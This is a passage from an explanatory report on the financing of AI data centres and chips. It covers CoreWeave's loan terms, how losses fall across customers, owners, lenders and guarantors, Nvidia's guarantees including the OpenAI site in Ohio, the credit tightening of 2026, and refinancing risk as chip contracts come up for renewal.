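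A breach lets lenders demand changes or early repayment, but it doesn't replace the missing income, and lenders may choose to wait. *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong* reports that lenders to another CoreWeave subsidiary did so in December 2025, postponing its first cover-ratio test to October 2027 after deliveries fell behind schedule. They also reduced its minimum reserve to $100 million for March and April 2026, and let CoreWeave fix breaches by adding money as often as necessary until late October 2026.

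Lenders on the May loan had less reason to demand a large reserve, since its customer contracts last until the debt matures. The August loan is closer to the example, with debt lasting about five years and contracts averaging three. CoreWeave's announcement of that loan doesn't mention keeping the surplus from the first three years. The cover-ratio test begins by the end of 2026, according to The Energy Mag, so it will have run for well over two years when the average contract ends.

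## Who absorbs the losses, and how lenders changed their terms in 2026

Lenders on AI hardware usually lose money only after other parties have lost theirs. That order protects them fairly well if one customer fails, but less if demand for chips falls everywhere, because the customers, the borrowers and some of the guarantors would weaken at the same time.

### The order of losses

Customers risk money as soon as they sign a contract, because they prepay part of it. Companies without a credit rating prepay 25% to 30% of the contract's value, according to Data Gravity. One that reserved 1,024 chips for four years at $3.25 per chip per hour would sign a $117 million contract and pay about $30 million before using a single chip. If the chip owner then went bankrupt, the customer might never get that money back. If the customer failed instead, the owner could use what remained of the prepayment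 to cover some of the lost rent.

Data Gravity likens prepayments to the owner's equity, but a lender shouldn't count the same money as both equity and later rent. In the worked loan, the three-year contract is worth $108, so a 20% prepayment would be $21.60, more than the $20 the borrower has to find for the hardware. But if the borrower deducts the prepayment evenly from later bills, the cash rent drops from $36 to $28.80 a year, and the debt cover ratio drops from about 1.5 to 1.14. The borrower has then put in none of its own money, and its income can fall much less before it no longer covers the debt payments.

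The owner's equity absorbs the next losses. The owner loses its surplus income first and then its stake in the machines. On the loans that CoreWeave guaranteed, it could also have to cover a shortfall with money from the rest of the company.

If the money still falls short, junior lenders lose before senior ones. Suppose the customer in the example loan fails after one year, when the borrower owes $66.40. Suppose also that 87% of the debt is senior and 13% junior, as in the financing of Anthropic's TPUs. The table shows how each group of lenders fares at different sale prices for the chips. The two lowest prices are the earlier estimates for orderly and distressed sales.

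| Sale proceeds | Left for the owner | Loss to junior lenders, owed $8.60 | Loss to senior lenders, owed $57.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $3.60 | None | None |
| $60 | None | $6.40 | None |
| $47 | None | $8.60 | $10.80 |
| $33 | None | $8.60 | $24.80 |

A guarantor of the senior debt would pay the amounts in the last column in place of the senior lenders, up to its limit. It comes last in the order only because the lenders have to use up the collateral first, as with Broadcom's backstop.

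Insurance companies are among the largest senior lenders, investing their policyholders' money in the loans rather than insuring them against default. Data Gravity names Apollo's Athene and KKR's Global Atlantic, and says such insurers mostly can't buy debt rated below investment grade. A loan that lost its investment-grade rating would therefore lose many of its potential buyers. Pension savers and mutual fund investors are exposed too. Schmedders notes that CDPQ, which manages Canadian pension money, joined CoreWeave's 2024 loan, and that one Fidelity mutual fund had more than 1.6% of its portfolio in CoreWeave bonds in August 2026.

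### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia's guarantees are much larger than Broadcom's. Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's August 2026 quarterly report, and the amount for the financing platforms comes from Data Gravity.

| Commitment | Size | When Nvidia would pay |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's unsold capacity | $6.3 billion at signing | CoreWeave can't sell the capacity to anyone else before April 2032 |
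| Other agreements on neoclouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion | The neocloud can't find another customer, typically over six years |
| Neoclouds' data-centre leases | Up to $3.5 billion | The neocloud defaults on its lease |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia signed for others to use | $20 billion | Nvidia can't pass the leases on |
| SB Energy's data centres for OpenAI | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults and the site is worth less than the guaranteed minimum |
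| August 2026 financing platforms | Up to $125 billion | Nvidia has chosen to support a project and it loses value |

Under the CoreWeave agreement of 9 September 2025, CoreWeave first sells what computing capacity it can to its own customers, and Nvidia must buy the rest, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. Its $6.3 billion, spread over six and a half years, comes to just under $1 billion a year. That would help with a few empty data halls, but it is small beside CoreWeave's $25.1 billion of debt and could not replace a customer as large as Microsoft.

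Nvidia introduced a broader version in mid-2026. A neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia agrees to rent whatever capacity the neocloud can't sell. The neocloud can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia may get a share of that revenue. In the example by Nishball and colleagues, the guaranteed rent averages 41% less than the rent on an ordinary six-year contract, so the neocloud absorbs a fall of that size before Nvidia's guarantee helps.

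The August financing platforms are much less firm. Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia says in its quarterly report that the documents are memorandums of understanding and may not lead to final agreements. It can choose whether to support the residual value of part of a project, so a lender can't rely on the reported $125 billion until Nvidia commits to a particular project.

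Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee is a signed contract. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, plans 4.25 gigawatts of data centres in Pike County, Ohio, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. According to the published form of the contract, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia gave the guarantee, so OpenAI's own promise to pay was evidently not enough.

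If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, or start a sale. It can also delay the decision for up to a year while covering the project's costs (The Next Web, *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, 2026). If the guaranteed minimum for one building were $10 billion and a new tenant or buyer brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. The article's title is slightly overstated, because Nvidia reports that the guarantee also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments.

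The filing supports the view that the guarantee leaves out the chips, because it defines the guaranteed value as "data center, power, and transmission related costs". Data Gravity adds that a separate clause treats Nvidia's equipment as "Guarantor Property", which Nvidia can repossess. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to its *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. Anyone who lends against those chips could have nearly twice the guarantee's maximum at stake, with no claim on the guarantee.

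The protection also takes effect building by building, beginning only in 2028, and Nvidia owes nothing for a building that isn't ready for use. Lenders to the construction project therefore need SB Energy to finish the buildings. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, after which lenders would depend on OpenAI alone, even if its rating later fell. OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

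### Whether the guarantors could pay in a slump

Critics object that Nvidia would have to pay just when its own business was doing badly. The State of AI asks whether anyone would want the Ohio site if OpenAI became insolvent, which is the event that triggers the guarantee. Data Gravity argues more broadly that customers, neoclouds, lenders and Nvidia are all relying on demand for AI to keep growing, so they are not the separate sources of protection they appear to be.

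Nvidia answers that the financing isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the rent, and that many other companies could use the site. But it warns in its risk disclosures that a new tenant or buyer may not be available on acceptable terms, and that future demand may depend on whether customers, including developers of open models, can earn enough revenue to keep investing.

The strength of the objection depends on why OpenAI fails. If OpenAI lost its customers to cheaper models while chips were still scarce, another lab or a company that hosts open-weight models would probably take over the site, and Nvidia might owe very little. If demand for computing fell everywhere, few companies would want a huge data centre in Ohio, and Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. Commoditisation of models leads naturally to the first case, and leads to the second only if it also cuts the industry's total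 use of chips.

Nvidia could afford a large claim today. If every building were in service and the site recovered 60% of a $105 billion guaranteed value, Nvidia would owe the remaining $42 billion. That is about three and a half months of its operating cash flow, which totaled $74.4 billion in the six months to July 2026.

In a long slump, Nvidia's bills to suppliers could use more cash than its guarantees. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion, or 93%, of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in October. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the October quarter's gross margin, Nvidia's cost of sales is about $117 billion a year, so the commitments equal more than three years of supplies. If sales halved,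 they would equal nearly seven years.

So the guarantee would probably hold if one lab failed. It is weaker against a collapse in chip sales, though it should still pay something. The claims would fall due over several years, and Nvidia's liability shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Google's backstops are less exposed to such a slump, because Google earns most of its money from advertising.

In July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion for OpenAI. Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the report, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record that month. The figure for the guarantee was later cut to $105 billion, and Fortune (2026) links the cut to concern about money circulating among AI companies.

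### From cheap loans to wary lenders

In the spring of 2026, large investors were still competing for AI debt. CoreWeave's A3-rated loan in March was its cheapest yet, but Data Gravity estimates that its spread was about twice that on ordinary single-A company debt. Lenders were already charging some extra interest because this kind of debt was new. In April, funds run by Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre, after putting about $18 billion into Meta's Hyperion the year before.

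By late October cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds in 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, which is based on Bloomberg's reporting. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports two broader counts, the $599 billion estimate and a Federal Reserve measure above $680 billion. In September JPMorgan calculated that AI companies' debt equalled 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing for the year, according to Tiarsmith's *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (2026).

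Worldwide AI debt issuance then fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the Financial Times, The New York Times and Axios. Monthly totals are a rough guide, because one deal can be worth tens of billions of dollars and companies can wait for better terms. The wider spread on CoreWeave's August loan is clearer evidence that lenders had become more demanding.

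By mid-October, CoreWeave's shares had lost almost a quarter of their value in one week, and one of its unsecured bonds yielded more than 15%, compared with an effective rate of 10% on its unsecured notes in March. Parekh reports that bond investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations.

Bond yields imply a default risk through a simple approximation:

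Yearly chance of default ≈ extra yield ÷ share of the money lost in a default

If the bond pays 11 percentage points more than a safe one, and investors expect to lose 60% in a default, the implied chance of default is about 18% a year. Over five years that comes to about 63%, close to the reported figure. Investors also want extra yield for taking the risk, so their actual forecast was probably lower. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market's moves irrational, and the shares recovered somewhat after Nvidia's Jensen Huang defended the company.

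The 15% applied to investors who are repaid after the secured lenders. An investor with a claim on a particular SPV's servers and on Meta's payments was much safer, though Meta's debt also became more expensive to insure.

Other borrowers were struggling too. SB Energy needs $174 billion to build what it has promised, mostly to OpenAI, but it has not completed a data centre and has paused its stock-market listing. Nebius has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs for its plans. Investment-grade bonds for American data centres yielded as much as 7.2% by late October, compared with 6.58% when Hyperion's bonds were sold a year earlier.

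By then, Pimco had cut its Hyperion and Oracle holdings by about half. Schmedders reports that Pimco sold at a profit, before heavy new issuance pushed bond prices down. S&P also changed its outlook on Meta to negative, which means it may lower Meta's credit rating. It did the same for Beignet, which issued Hyperion's bonds, and for Sopaipilla, which raised about $12.5 billion for a Meta data centre in El Paso. Anyone who held both vehicles' bonds and Meta's own had three investments that depended on Meta.

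The ECB warned in November that AI debt ties parts of the financial system together in this way, so a loss of confidence could lower the value of many investments at once and make new projects harder to finance. Schmedders adds that a cut in a large customer's spending plans could be enough to cause this, even without a default. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential obligations at just over $4 trillion, including debt and commitments off their balance sheets.

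### Did lenders fear cheaper models?

Most accounts of the tightening blame something other than competition between models. The table gives the reasons reported for each event.

| Event | Reported reasons | Connection to cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in issuance, June to September | Delayed projects, public opposition, revenue that will arrive later than borrowers assumed | Possible, through the late revenue |
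| CoreWeave's bond yields, October | Heavy debts, and building leases much longer than its customer contracts | None given |
| Data-centre bond yields of up to 7.2%, October | Too many new bonds, high government bond yields, doubts about when AI will make a profit | Possible, through the doubts about profit |
| Pimco's sales, by late October | Taking profits before the supply of bonds lowered prices | None given |
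| S&P's negative outlook on two Meta vehicles | Both depend on Meta | None given |
| ECB warning, November | Shared exposure, and a possible loss of confidence | Cheaper models named as one threat to earnings |

The most common explanation for the rise in data-centre yields is the supply of debt. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, Baird-Remba (2026) reports credit strategists' complaint that companies give investors too little warning of new bonds. A fund that limits how much it lends to any one industry may have to turn down a good loan because it already holds too much AI debt. Interest rates also contributed, since some US government bonds were yielding more than at any time since 2002. Part of the rise would have happened without any new worry about AI.

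Delays were a separate problem, because a data centre earns no rent until it is finished, however good its customer's models are. At least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, by one count in Parekh's article. The research firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned pipeline was credible. Nscale, a neocloud, has a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic can leave if a large site in West Virginia falls behind schedule.

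Chip rents also suggest that lenders were not reacting to a fall in what chips earn. H100s rented for more in late November than in March, and Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year. If cheap models had been reducing the value of chips, rents should have fallen as lenders tightened their terms.

Cheaper models could also have contributed, but these reports don't separate out their effect. Doubts about when AI will become profitable are partly doubts about what labs can charge. OpenAI, whose contracts support much of SB Energy's and Oracle's construction, had barely increased its annualised revenue since September. The evidence that cheaper models played a part is indirect, though, whereas the reports explicitly cite debt supply, delays and dependence on a few customers.

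### Refinancing and the first renewals

A borrower that has not earned enough to repay a debt when it falls due has to refinance. The new lender sets the terms, so the borrower can fail even if its chips earn as much as before.

Suppose the loan in the worked example came due after three years with $35.70 outstanding, and the chips could earn $30 a year, after running costs, for two more years. A lender that charged 8% interest and required a cover ratio of 1.35 would lend up to $39.60, enough to repay the old loan. A lender that charged 15% and required a ratio of 1.5 would lend only $32.50. The borrower would then be $3.20 short, even though its customer was still paying the original rent.

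Scheduled customer payments should cover much of the debt CoreWeave must repay by the end of 2027, so it won't need to refinance the full amount. Its building leases, which Parekh says run for 15 years or more, are harder to match with income. CoreWeave will need several generations of customers, and probably several rounds of borrowing for new chips, before the leases end.

The 2023 and 2024 chip contracts start coming up for renewal in 2027. According to Data Gravity, the renewals are a more important test than any depreciation schedule, because lenders have so far avoided having to find out what old chips are worth. The renewals will show what customers will pay for a working cluster that is three or four years old, which can't be learned from the few public records of used-chip sales.

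The renewals should matter little for the oldest loans. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's 2023 loan last as long as the loan, so payments from those customers should repay the lenders before the chips have to be re-let. The renewals will matter more to lenders on newer deals such as the August loan, which outlasts its contracts. If a customer that agreed to pay $4.00 an hour in 2023 renewed at $2.95, the H100 rate in late November, the owner's rent would fall 26%. The borrower in the worked loan could just survive that, since it can withstand a fall of up to 28%.

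Renewals could be poor even if demand for AI grows. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Internet traffic kept growing fast, but Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 and its lenders lost billions of dollars. The industry had laid far more cable than it needed, and better equipment let each strand carry much more data. If demand doubles while capacity quadruples, a full network becomes half empty, and its owners cut prices to fill it.

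Chips are still scarce, so owners will probably negotiate the first renewals while customers have few alternatives. Poor renewals in that market would be a serious warning to lenders, who could infer much less about 2029 from good ones.
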